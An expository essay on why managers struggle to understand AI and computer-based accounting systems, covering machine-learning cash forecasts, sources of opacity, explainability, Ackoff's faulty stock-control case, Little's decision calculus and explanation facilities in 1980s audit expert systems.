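# AI accounting and management systems that managers do not understand

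## The systems and what it means to understand them

An accounting information system is software that records an organisation's transactions, such as sales, purchases, wages and payments, as single entries. It turns them into the published accounts and into figures that people inside the organisation can act on. Bhimani, Cinquini and Malmi (2025), in *What happens at the interface of digitalisation and accounting?*, say these systems usually collect and aggregate transaction data and supply information for decisions. Management accounting is the part of this work that produces costs, budgets and forecasts for people inside the organisation. The controller is the accountant who prepares and interprets these figures. The manager is the person who then orders stock, sets a price or asks the bank for a loan. In a small firm, one person may do both jobs.

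An accountant with a calculator and enough time could repeat much of the arithmetic in such software. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind most of the newer forecasting tools, a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions match past records as closely as possible. Those numbers together form the rule that leads from the data to the prediction, and no programmer writes that rule down. A manager can therefore end up acting on a figure that neither she nor her controller could reproduce. The management theorist Russell Ackoff complained in 1967 that managers did not understand their ordinary business computer systems, and machine learning makes the problem harder.

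### What AI does for controllers and managers

Forecasting is the simplest use of these systems. *The Smart Alliance* (2024), a report by the international accountancy body ACCA, surveyed more than 900 accounting leaders who already used AI. It gives the simple example of a model that estimates which invoices customers will pay late, using payment histories, signs of each client's financial health and figures on the wider economy. Sales forecasts work the same way, but use past orders instead of past payments.

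Cost estimation uses a similar model for products that do not exist yet. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied this at a German car manufacturer, where cost experts estimate what a product will cost while engineers can still change the design. An early estimate is more useful because more of the design can still change, but that also makes it less reliable.

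Anomaly detection picks out unusual journal entries in a company's accounts. A journal entry records one transaction, with its amount, its date, the accounts it affects and the person who posted it. A detection model scores each entry by how far it departs from the usual pattern, and a person reviews the high-scoring entries. A round sum that a director posts at midnight on the last day of the financial year would score high, but may be innocent. Language models draft text, and ACCA's case studies include a "Writing Engine" at the UK's Government Internal Audit Agency. Some language models now also run as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

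Most of these are decision-support systems, which give a person a forecast, warning or recommendation and leave the decision to that person. This arrangement makes sense only if the person can do something useful with the output besides accept it.

The figures on adoption come largely from consultancies that sell advice on the subject. Gartner's *Finance AI Adoption Remains Steady in 2025* (2025) reports that 59% of 183 finance leaders surveyed in mid-2025 said their departments used AI, compared with 58% a year earlier and 37% in 2023. Among departments that had adopted it, 49% used it to organise and retrieve internal knowledge, 37% to automate payments to suppliers and 34% to detect errors and anomalies (Gartner, 2025). Gartner (2026) lists forecasting, despite its prominence, among the uses that finance leaders rated lowest, and reports that 63% of finance organisations found implementation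 in 2025 slower than they had expected.

### A wholesaler's cash forecast

Suppose a wholesaler sells catering supplies on 30 days' credit to several hundred hotels, restaurants and shops. On the first working day of each month, its accounting system sends the finance manager a forecast of how much cash customers will pay in that month. The October forecast is £2.4 million, and wages, rent and suppliers will cost £2.3 million. If she believes the forecast, she pays everyone on time without drawing on the bank's credit line.

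The system reaches its figure in two steps. For every unpaid invoice *i*, a model estimates the probability *pᵢ* that the customer will pay within the month. The software then multiplies each probability by the amount of the invoice, *aᵢ*, and adds up the results:

*F* = Σ *aᵢpᵢ*

If three invoices of £40,000, £25,000 and £10,000 have payment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the forecast is £36,000 + £15,000 + £2,000 = £53,000. The sum is useful because overestimates and underestimates tend to offset each other over hundreds of invoices, even though no customer is likely to pay exactly 60% of an invoice. It stops being useful when one invoice is very large, or when many customers start to pay late for the same reason.

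The probabilities are harder to understand. The model in the example consists of 500 decision trees. Each is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer's last payment was late or whether the invoice is above £5,000, that ends in a number. The fitting procedure built the trees one after another from four years of settled invoices, with each new tree correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. For a new invoice, the software adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a probability. This widely used method is called gradient boosting. Hammann and Wouters presented a version of it to the car maker's cost experts as the accurate but hard-to-explain option.

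### Four levels of understanding

Whether the finance manager "understands" this system depends on which of four things one means.

| Level | What the finance manager can do | Where she could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Open the forecast, choose the month, export the figures, correct a wrong due date | A manual or an afternoon's training |
| Principle | Say that the figure is a sum of invoice amounts weighted by probabilities, and that the probabilities come from past payments | A short course or a page of plain description |
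| Behaviour | Say how far the forecast usually misses, and for which customers and months it misses badly | A record of past forecasts against actual receipts |
| Reason | Say why October's figure is £200,000 below September's | An account of this particular calculation |

A manager can have any one of these kinds of understanding with little of the rest. Many people operate a forecasting screen fluently but know nothing else about the system. A colleague who has compared every forecast with the bank statement for two years may know that it runs high each January and is nearly useless for customers who joined in the last six months, without ever having heard of a decision tree. A new graduate with a course in data science could draw the trees but would accept the January forecast without knowing that it runs high. Even the developer who built the model, and who knows both its principle and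 its test results, has to run a further calculation to say why the October forecast fell, because the answer is spread across 500 trees. A manager who reads "lower because several hotels have begun to pay late" on the screen learns a reason for the drop, but not how often forecasts of such drops turn out to be right.

Different errors call for different levels of understanding. Suppose that the wholesaler's largest customer owes £300,000, has never paid late, and agreed with the sales director in September to move from 30 days' credit to 60. The model has no input for contract terms. It gives the invoice a probability of 0.95, so £285,000 of the £2.4 million forecast will not arrive in October, and the manager will have about £2.1 million to meet bills of £2.3 million. The record of past errors won't help her, because nothing like this has happened before. A correct explanation of the output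 would cite the customer's excellent payment history, which doesn't reflect the new terms. She could catch the error if she understood the principle behind the model. If she knows that the probabilities come only from past payments, and she heard about the new terms at Monday's meeting, she can work out that the forecast is too high.

This weakness is common in forecasts based on past data. *Limits of artificial intelligence in controlling and the ways forward* argues more generally that machine planning is limited in what it can capture in volatile and complex environments, and that controllers should be realistic about its accuracy.

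### Three sources of opacity, and which of them training could cure

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot follow its workings, so the same forecast can be opaque to the finance manager and clear enough to its developer. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends her scheme from models to the whole process around them.

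The first category in her scheme is secrecy, where a firm conceals its data, model or procedures to protect its commercial interests. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. The wholesaler's supplier might likewise decline to list the inputs to its model. The manager could not solve that problem by studying the system, but a better contract or a legal duty to disclose might help.

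Of the reasons a manager may not understand a system, lack of technical training is the one a course can remove. If she has the documentation but does not know what a decision tree is, someone can teach her in an hour, and she will then understand the principle behind the system.

The remaining source is the scale and complexity of the model, and the mismatch between its mathematics and the way people reason. Training people is not enough to overcome it. Although anyone can read one of the 500 trees in a minute, nobody can keep all of them in mind and see how they jointly produce 0.95 for one invoice and 0.6 for another. Cobbe and colleagues note that such models are hard to follow even for the technically literate. The sources can also overlap, as when a supplier keeps secret a model that people could not understand even if they saw it.

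Training could therefore remove one of Burrell's three forms of opacity. It can teach managers two of the four levels of understanding, operation and principle. It does not give them the reason for an output, and it helps them understand a system's behaviour only indirectly, by teaching them to keep a record of forecasts and outcomes and to read it properly.

Cobbe and colleagues add another source, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who build and run a system never think to record the organisational facts that would later explain its results. If someone at the wholesaler disconnected the feed of credit ratings in March and made no note of it, the manager could inspect the entire model and still not learn why the forecasts got worse in April. Drawing on Stohl and colleagues, they also warn that too much information can obscure as effectively as too little.

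### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

People often use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" as if they were interchangeable. Transparency is disclosure of a system's data, design, records and limits, whether or not the reader can follow them. If the supplier hands over the code for all 500 trees, the system is transparent even though the finance manager still does not understand it. Explainability is the degree to which a system's outputs can be accounted for in terms a given user understands, so it varies with the user. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, which must be simple enough for a person to follow directly from inputs to output. The wholesaler could use an interpretable model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to customers who paid their last three invoices on time, 0.7 to those who were late once and 0.4 to everyone else, and the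 manager could check any forecast on paper. Such models are usually somewhat less accurate, a trade-off that Hammann and Wouters call the interpretability problem.

The alternative is to keep the 500 trees and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method calculates after the opaque model has made its prediction. An example could be "Lower because several hotels have begun to pay late." Post-hoc explanations, unlike interpretable models, raise the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation describes what actually produced the output.

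Usage varies, and the best-known official definitions differ from these. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" it made a decision, and interpretability for "why", including what the output means to the user. This "why" is close to the reason level above. The framework puts knowledge of where a system fails under validity and reliability, which organisations establish by testing. That placement is sensible, because managers learn which months a forecast predicts poorly by measuring its errors, and an explanation of the October figure does not replace those measurements.

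What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) separates reasons from explanations with the example of a bank customer who asks why she did not get a loan. That the algorithm returned a "no" is a reason, but it explains nothing to her. Besold and Uckelman argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question and leaves the hearer able to act in a more informed way. It must at least approximate the truth, but need not be strictly true. *Black Box Blues* (2026), a podcast episode from CCAB, the joint body of the UK's accountancy institutes, draws much the same distinction. It describes an illustrative audit firm whose software flags transactions as high-risk while nobody on the team can tell the client why. The script for the episode's AI-voiced hosts includes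 the line "'The AI identified them as anomalous' is not an explanation."

Besold and Uckelman's last condition is hard to reconcile with faithfulness. An account simple enough for the manager to use may leave out most of what the 500 trees did, but a complete account would be useless to her. Anyone who writes explanations for non-experts has to decide how much to leave out, and a manager usually can't tell how much is missing.

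### The concern as four claims

Sakhno, Tkal and colleagues (2025) state bluntly in *AI Era in Reporting and Managerial Accounting* that the hardest part of working with AI is "the inability to understand how it operates". They also see a "significant gap between the technological offerings and the professional field's capacity for adaptation". Their evidence is thin. They asked 947 people recruited through Facebook what they knew about AI and thought of it, which does not establish how fast the gap is growing or what harm it does. The statement is useful mainly because it combines several claims that could be true or false independently of each other.

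The claim about pace is that systems change faster than managers learn them. ACCA's survey is loosely consistent with this. Only 31% of the organisations, all already using AI, had training programmes for its responsible use, and fewer than a third had policies on matters such as transparency or explainability. Gartner's flat adoption figures for 2024 and 2025 are a reason for some caution, although a department can use AI for years while its supplier replaces the model every quarter. Rapid change also affects some kinds of understanding more than others. A manager's grasp of the principle behind the wholesaler's forecast would still apply after most updates, but the two-year record of the forecast's errors loses much of its value when a new model arrives.

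The claim about reliance is that managers act on the outputs of systems they do not understand. *AI Failures and Financial Judgment* (2026), in a management accounting journal, treats the proper amount of reliance as an open question for the profession. Managers can rely on a system too little as well as too much. Hammann and Wouters point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. For example, a finance manager might ignore a sound forecast and borrow £200,000 she does not need. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

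One claim is that managers who do not understand a system cannot detect errors in its output. International Accounting Bulletin, writing about an ACCA report on the subject, links explainability to accountants' ability to understand a system and be sceptical of it. Managers can sometimes check a result without knowing how the system produced it, as the wholesaler can by looking at its bank statement within a month. This is harder with a cost estimate for a car that reaches production years later, and harder still with a fraudulent journal entry that the software failed to flag, which may never come to light.

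The remedy claim is that transparency and explanations would fix these problems. ACCA's *Explainable AI* holds that AI that supports people rather than replacing them works best when they understand what it is doing. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that explaining the model is enough, because problems often begin outside it, in the purpose someone chose for it or an assumption nobody revisited. The wholesaler's missing contract terms are an example. *AI and the Production of Truth in Accounting Practices* (2026) argues that professional courage fails without support from standards, education, regulation and the organisation itself. NIST expects transparency to increase confidence in a system by improving understanding. But confidence is the wrong measure for this claim, since a manager can become more confident in a forecast that is £285,000 too high. The claim needs evidence that managers who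 receive explanations catch more of the bad outputs and keep more of the good ones.

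## 1960 to 1979: the first computer systems for managers

People worried about keeping up with their machines before businesses used machine learning. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), lectured on the problem in Chicago in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may in principle be able to understand every machine they build, but he was concerned that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task.

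Wiener argued that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. To prevent an accident, a person needs a switch that stops the machine and must also know in time to use it. Wiener compared a person without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. His business example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could be bankrupted by a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance, and that if nobody can interfere once a machine has started, its owners had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

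Wiener was thinking mainly of machines that learn. IBM had a checkers (draughts) program that used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought that the designer of such a program lacked an effective grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. He used "pace" to mean the speed at which a machine acts, not how often suppliers replace systems, although either can leave a manager's knowledge out of date.

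Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints lines from the reply, in which he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified", even though computers had by then outgrown some of the limits Wiener had expected to hold them back.

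Those lines are a fair answer to anyone who fears a machine with a will of its own, but they do not answer the argument about time. A program that contains only what its programmer put there also contains his mistakes, and if nobody notices a mistake for a year, knowing who made it does little to help the owner. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", a view closer to Samuel's than their dispute in *Science* suggests.

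### The stock-control system that ordered too soon

Russell Ackoff, who worked in operations research at the University of Pennsylvania, came across a mistake of this kind at a medium-sized company. Operations research applies mathematical models to problems such as stock, queues and schedules. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) describes how the company's chairman asked him for help with a request from one of its larger divisions. About a year earlier, the division had bought some $2 million of equipment for a computer system that controlled production and stock and sent reports to its managers. It now wanted to replace this with newly announced equipment that cost several times as much, and had attached a long justification. The chairman admitted that he could not judge it.

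Ackoff attended a long briefing at the division. The system was large, but its logic was fairly simple. For every part, it stored a maximum stock level and a reorder point, the level at which the computer should order more. The computer tracked the stock, placed the orders and printed many reports on what it had done.

He then asked whether many parts had been above the new maximum when the system was installed. There were many, so he asked for a list of about thirty and some graph paper. With the help of the system's designer, he began to plot the stock of the first part from old daily reports. The parts were well chosen, because a part that starts above its maximum needs no orders until its stock runs down. The level at which the computer first orders more is the reorder point the program is using. The computer placed the first order when the stock fell to the maximum.

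The designer was surprised and said that Ackoff had, by sheer luck, found one of the system's few errors. They kept plotting and found that the computer had repeatedly reordered the part too early, so its stock had never fallen much below the maximum. The program was using the maximum stock level as the reorder point, and it made the same mistake for more than half of the parts on the list.

Suppose a part has a reorder point of 200 and a maximum of 1,000, the factory uses 20 a day, and deliveries arrive overnight.

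| | Intended rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| The computer orders when | stock falls to 200 | stock falls below 1,000 |
| Size of each order | 800 | 20 |
| Time between orders | 40 working days | 1 working day |
| Average stock | 600 | about 990 |

Under the intended rule, stock falls steadily from 1,000 to 200 and then jumps back, so the average is (1,000 + 200) / 2 = 600. Under the faulty rule, it moves between 1,000 and 980, so the average is about 990. The factory therefore holds about 390 more units than it needs to and places forty times as many orders. If each unit costs $10, and interest, storage and spoilage come to 2% of its value a month, the extra stock costs $78 a month. Nobody would notice that on one part, but on 2,000 such parts it comes to $156,000 a month.

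Ackoff's own estimate for the division was similar in size. By the end of the day, he had calculated that the system was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. At that rate, the company would lose almost $1.8 million a year, close to the price of the original equipment. He recommended that the division redesign the system as soon as possible and that the company refuse the new equipment for now.

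He had also asked about parts that the factory only used together, such as matched nuts and bolts. The previous day's withdrawals of the two parts in each pair should have been roughly equal, but for more than half of the pairs they were very different, and nobody could explain why. So the stock figures may have been wrong, apart from any problem with the rule that the program applied to them.

The fault was probably harder to notice because it left the company with too much stock, which did not disrupt production. If the program had ordered too late, production would have stopped for lack of parts and someone would have complained. The daily reports had recorded the stock levels all along, but people could not necessarily take them in. Ackoff mentions a daily stock report of about 600 pages that circulated among managers at a company he does not name.

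Samuel's principle holds in this case, since the computer did exactly what its program specified. Wiener's conclusion also holds, but for a different reason from the one he gave. Understanding came about a year late because none of the managers had asked, not because of the machine's speed. One visitor with graph paper could find the fault in a day.

### What a manager should have to understand

Ackoff believed that the managers had not asked his obvious, simple questions because they felt incompetent to do so, and that they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control. He blamed the fifth of the five assumptions in his paper that he found behind most systems of the time, which was that managers need to learn only how to operate an information system, not how it works. Designers gave managers easy access to the system and assured them that they needed to know nothing more.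 This left managers unable to evaluate the system as a whole, and often afraid to try in case they showed their ignorance in public. Much of the control of the organisation then passed to the system's designers and operators, who in his experience seldom had any competence in management.

He proposed that no company should install such a system until it has trained the managers who will use it "to evaluate and hence control it rather than be controlled by it". Evaluating a system takes more than knowing its design. The designer in the stock-control case knew better than anyone how the system was supposed to work, and the fault still surprised him. In terms of the levels of understanding set out earlier, he knew the principle but had never checked the behaviour, so a course that taught the managers everything he knew would not have prepared them for the fault either.

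Ackoff describes a system, under development and partly in operation at another company, that shows more clearly what he meant by evaluation. The company divided its market into about 200 areas, with a computer model for each. Every month the marketing manager and his staff entered their tentative decisions, read the forecast, and changed the decisions until the forecast was what they wanted. At the end of the month the computer compared each area's forecast with the actual result. If the difference was greater than chance would explain, the company's operations researchers looked for the cause, and adjusted the model if the cause was permanent. For example, if sales in an area normally fall within 500 units of a forecast of 10,000, the researchers would investigate a result of 8,000 but not one of 9,700.

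A manager can run this kind of check without following the equations in the model. He needs a forecast written down in advance, a result to compare with it, and people assigned to investigate the difference. The investigations can take a lot of work. With 200 areas and a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty, researchers will have to investigate about ten areas every month even if all of the models are perfect. Ackoff accepted this extra work because he thought designers should assume from the start that their system will be deficient "in many and significant ways". He also wanted managers to take part in the design, and warned that those who would not spend time on it were unlikely to use the system well.

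All of this rests on one consultant's experience. Ackoff does not name the company, and he calls his calculations "quick and dirty". The case shows that a simple fault can persist for about a year in a system that nobody feels able to question. Ackoff's judgement that the training he recommends would have prevented this is reasonable, but he offers no comparison with a division whose managers had received it.

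### Little's decision calculus

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, found that the managers he wanted to help would not use his profession's models at all, whereas Ackoff's managers had accepted a system they did not understand. In *Comments on “Models and Managers”*, Little (2004) called his 1970 paper a protest and listed what had been wrong. Good models were hard to find, and good estimates of the numbers in them were harder to find. Most models left out something critical. Managers did not understand the models, so they naturally rejected them and fell back on very simple ideas of their own, often considering one factor at a time. The difference from Ackoff's case may be that a stock-control program places its orders whether or not a manager understands it, while a model that recommends an advertising budget has no effect until a manager agrees.

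The 1970 paper, *Models and Managers*, proposed what Little called a decision calculus, a set of numerical procedures that processes data and the manager's own judgements to help with a decision. It set six requirements:

- Simple: the manager can easily understand the model.
- Robust: it is hard to get absurd answers from it.
- Easy to control: the manager knows what inputs would produce a given output.
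- Adaptive: the manager or analyst can adjust it as new information arrives.
- Complete: it includes the important phenomena, even where someone has to estimate their effect by judgement.
- Easy to communicate with: the manager can change the inputs quickly, and can get and understand the results.

Little's own example was a computer model for setting advertising budgets, which several product managers were then trying out. At its centre is a curve that relates advertising to sales or market share. *Market Response Model*, an online text on marketing research, gives the curve in this form:

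*Y* = *b* + (*a* − *b*) · *Xᶜ* / (*d* + *Xᶜ*)

Here *X* is advertising spending and *Y* is the response, such as the brand's market share. The share cannot fall below *b* or rise above *a*, and *c* and *d* set the shape of the curve between them. According to *Market Response Model*, a value of *c* above 1 gives an S-shaped curve, in which the first spending has little effect, further spending has more, and spending beyond that has less and less.

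A product manager can set all four numbers without knowing any of this, by answering four questions about her brand. Suppose she now spends $1 million a year on advertising and has a 10% share. She judges that the share would drop to 6% with no advertising, would never exceed 16% however much she spent, and would reach 12% if she spent $1.5 million. The first two judgements give *b* = 6 and *a* = 16. With *X* in millions of dollars, her current spending and share give 1 / (*d* + 1) = 0.4, so *d* = 1.5. Her estimate for $1.5 million then gives *c* = 2. The model predicts a share of about 13.3% if she spends $2 million.

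Suppose each point of market share brings in $300,000 of profit a year before advertising costs. Raising advertising from $1 million to $1.5 million adds two points, worth $600,000, for a net gain of $100,000. Spending another $500,000 adds only about 1.3 points, worth roughly $380,000, for a net loss of about $120,000.

The example shows how such a curve meets the requirements. It is simple because its inputs answer questions that a product manager already thinks about. It is robust because its floor and ceiling limit the predicted share, whereas a straight line through the same two spending levels would predict a share of 106% for a budget of $25 million. It is adaptive because the manager can spend the $1.5 million, see what share she gets and correct her estimate. In 1970 communication was through time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once. By Little's account,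 this had made the communication requirement much easier to meet. A product manager could try a budget, see the result and try another.

Because the model is easy to control, the manager can see that the recommendation depends heavily on her guess of 12%. If the true figure were 11%, the extra $500,000 would bring in only $300,000, and she would lose money on it. A more sophisticated model might well hide an assumption like that. But a manager who knows which input produces which output can also adjust her guesses until the model supports the budget she wanted. The model makes her reasoning consistent and open to inspection, and a colleague can challenge any of her four answers, but it does not show whether those answers are right.

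### Simplicity against completeness

Completeness is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others. The curve above leaves out price, competitors' advertising, the quality of the advertisements and the delay before they take effect. Each may matter, but each adds numbers that the manager has to supply. With five factors and four numbers for each, she has to make twenty estimates, and there are ten pairs of factors that can influence each other. Well before the model gets that large, she can no longer see why its recommendation changed.

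Little answered that meeting both demands means leaving out whatever is unimportant, which works if someone knows what is unimportant. Ackoff gives an example of how hard to get and how valuable this knowledge can be. Market researchers at an oil company asked marketing managers what determined sales at a service station. The managers named almost seventy variables. The researchers added about half as many again and built a forecasting equation from the thirty-five or so that proved statistically significant. An operations research team then predicted sales better with one variable, the flow of traffic. The team later explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping, which also accounted for most of the other variables. Ackoff argued more generally that people ask for more variables when they understand less.

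The service stations show that a simple model sometimes beats a complicated one, but not that a good simple model always exists. If fifteen things matter in a business, its model will either have important gaps or be too complicated for its managers to follow. It seems safer to relax the requirement for completeness than the one for simplicity, provided that the manager knows what the model leaves out, because she can then allow for it herself. If she can't follow the model, she doesn't know what to allow for. Little would probably have disliked this conclusion. He said the drive for completeness was the main difference between his approach and earlier practice, because it pushed people to look for data they would otherwise have done without.

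Tests of whether such models improved decisions gave mixed results. Little reports two field experiments, by Edelman in 1965 and by Fudge and Lodish in 1977, in which people who used a model that included their own estimates decided better than a comparison group without one. McIntyre got a similar result in a laboratory study in 1980. But in two sets of experiments that Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin published in 1981, subjects made worse decisions on average with the model. These studies compared having a model with not having one, so they do not show how much the subjects' understanding of it contributed. They do show that a manager who can follow a model, and has supplied its numbers herself, will not necessarily decide better with it.

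Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and retail, suggested to Little that models be divided into those that run automatically and those that a manager directs. Automatic models, such as those that set the reorder points for millions of items in shops, have to be very accurate, but after a period of testing they can run as black boxes. Where a manager directs the model and takes responsibility for the decision, Fisher had found that simplicity and transparency won "every time". He said that most of his own failures came from offering such managers sophisticated models whose advice they would not follow. He added that people who have used a simple model for a while may tire of looking after it and switch to an automatic one. Little concluded that managers can come to trust a complex model if it has worked well often enough. The division that Ackoff visited had an automatic system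 but had evidently not tested it first.

In 1979 Little forecast a great increase in marketing data, and by the mid-1980s data and computing power in packaged consumer goods had grown about a thousandfold. The firms that sold supermarket data used models of how prices and promotions work to produce measures such as the extra sales from a promotion. Managers called these results "data" and tended not to realise that models had produced them, so they could not reject the models for being hard to understand.

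### Ackoff's criticism after fifty years

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, which reuses Ackoff's title, Lyytinen and Grover (2017) revisited his five points for an age of cheap storage and very large data sets. They found that his criticisms had held up to some extent but needed restating. They kept his view that information alone does not improve decisions. They restated his complaint about irrelevant information, saying that managers cannot find what is relevant in an enormous mass of data. They changed his fifth point the most. In their view, managers can no longer understand how these systems work, and their task is to get useful results from them in their own line of business.

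Their reason is complexity. Ackoff's stock-control system did one fairly isolated job, whereas the software that now runs a large company links rules from many departments, well beyond any one manager's field. Lyytinen and Grover cite a system at Heathrow Airport that uses several models to make hundreds of real-time decisions about gates, refuelling and crews. No manager could work out how it reaches a particular solution. Lyytinen and Grover think a manager should still know the general inputs, understand what influences what in the business, question the assumptions and judge the results. The head of a call centre who does not understand the model that reallocates calls between agents can still measure whether one version works better than another. The manager remains responsible whether or not they understand the model, because its designers do not know the business well enough to take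 responsibility.

Ackoff's rule requires managers to be able to evaluate a system, and his preferred method was to compare forecasts with results. Read this way, his paper largely agrees with Lyytinen and Grover's, although they take him to require that managers understand how a system functions. Their paper is an essay that argues from examples, mainly from the business press and their own fieldwork, and they call their analysis "relatively abstract". They advise managers to grasp the causal logic of the business, which is in tension with their advice to move quickly to rules that work without spending much time on why.

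Judging a system by its results is also the kind of feedback Wiener wrote about, and it works only if the results arrive before the damage is done. The head of a call centre can see within a day that customers are waiting longer, but the owner of Wiener's bottle factory doesn't see the result until six months after he needed it.

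## 1980 to 2006: expert systems that explained their advice

Auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are sound, often have no later result to compare their conclusions with, unlike a manager who can compare a monthly forecast with what happened that month. O'Leary and Watkins noted in *Review of Expert Systems in Auditing* in 1989 that many audit problems give no feedback on whether the answer was right, so people judge an auditor's work by the written record of the process. An auditor who takes advice from a computer therefore needs some other way to decide whether to accept it. The expert systems of the 1980s seemed to offer one because they could display reasons for their advice.

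An expert system is a program that applies experienced people's rules of thumb to a particular case. Large accounting firms hoped that these programs would cut labour costs and let junior staff draw on scarce expertise. According to O'Leary and Watkins, the first one for auditing was AUDITOR, from 1983. It estimated the probability that each of a large client's unpaid customer balances would prove uncollectable.

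### How a chain of rules reaches a conclusion

A knowledge base holds the rules, which the builders usually compile by questioning practitioners. A separate program, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply to the case. People can read the rules because a person wrote each one.

Suppose a chain of shops owes a furniture maker £200,000. The furniture maker has set aside an allowance of £20,000, which is the part of the debt it expects to lose. Its auditor uses a system with four rules, far fewer than a real one would need:

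1. If a balance is more than 90 days overdue and the customer has paid nothing since the year end, the balance is slow.
2. If the customer made a loss in its latest accounts, the customer is short of cash.
3. If a balance is slow, the customer is short of cash and the seller holds no security, the balance is doubtful.
4. If a balance is doubtful and the allowance is less than half of it, the allowance is too low.

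The inference engine can work backwards from the question of whether the allowance is too low. Rule 4 could answer that, but only if the balance is doubtful. Rule 3 could establish that the balance is doubtful, but only if it is slow, which rule 1 determines. The conditions of rule 1 are plain facts, so the system asks the auditor for them. She enters that the balance is 120 days overdue and that no money has come in since the year end. All the conditions of rule 1 now hold, so the rule "fires" and the other rules can use its conclusion.

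The system then asks about the customer's accounts, which show a loss, and rule 2 fires. The auditor confirms that there is no security, which completes rule 3. Since £20,000 is less than half of £200,000, rule 4 fires too, and the system reports that the allowance is at least £80,000 too low. If the furniture maker accepts this, its reported profit falls by the same amount.

Real systems were larger, and their conclusions were often less definite. O'Leary and Watkins describe a system with about 450 decision points for judging whether a company could stay in business. They also quote a rule from EDP-XPERT, a system for auditing computer controls, whose conclusion is only that there is "strong suggestive evidence" that the controls over data loss are adequate.

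### Trace, justification and strategy

Researchers distinguished three kinds of explanation that such a system could give.

| Kind | Question it answers | Explanation for the shops' balance |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which rules fired? | The balance is 120 days overdue with no payment since the year end, so it is slow (rule 1). The customer made a loss, so it is short of cash (rule 2). There is no security, so the balance is doubtful (rule 3). The allowance is less than half of the balance, so it is too low (rule 4). |
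| Justification | Why does rule 2 hold? | A company that spends more than it earns uses up the cash it needs to pay suppliers. |
| Strategy | Why did the system proceed in this order? | Recent payments come first because a paid debt needs no further work. Customers' accounts take longer to obtain, so the system asks for them only when a balance is slow. |

The trace comes from MYCIN, a 1970s medical system that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply, and when it gave a conclusion, she could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led to it (Lacave and Díez, 2004, *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*).

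A trace is easy to produce, because the program only has to record the rules it fires and translate them into English. It is also accurate, since it lists the rules that produced the output. But Lacave and Díez point out that it is very difficult to get a coherent argument out of a long chain of rules, and even a short trace does not show whether the rules are good. Suppose the shops' loss came entirely from reducing the stated value of a warehouse, which uses no cash. The trace would be accurate, but the conclusion would be wrong. An auditor who read the justification could see that the reason for rule 2 does not apply to this customer.

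A strategy explanation helps the auditor find a different kind of error by showing her the order of the system's questions and the reason for that order. For example, she can work out that the system will rate as safe a customer that still pays on time but is close to collapse, because it never checks the customer's accounts.

The rules alone cannot supply either of these explanations. Rule 2 links a loss to a shortage of cash but does not include the reason, so someone has to write that down as well. Lacave and Díez describe two systems that stored the extra knowledge. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, kept its strategy in separate higher-level rules. XPLAIN generated its advice program from a model of causes and effects in its subject, and recorded the steps so that it could later justify what the program did.

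Wick and his colleagues instead treated explanation as a separate task from reasoning. They observed that people explaining how they solved a problem skip steps and sometimes add arguments they did not use to find the answer. An explanation of this kind may not match the system's reasoning, even though a person can read every rule in the system.

### An experiment with twenty auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was little evidence that explanations influenced users. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic audit tasks, and examined how each of its three kinds of explanation (trace, justification and strategy) changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification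 changed attitudes the most.

The shops' balance suggests a reason. Most of the trace consists of facts that the auditor typed in herself, so she learns little from it. The justification adds a reason for drawing the conclusion from those facts.

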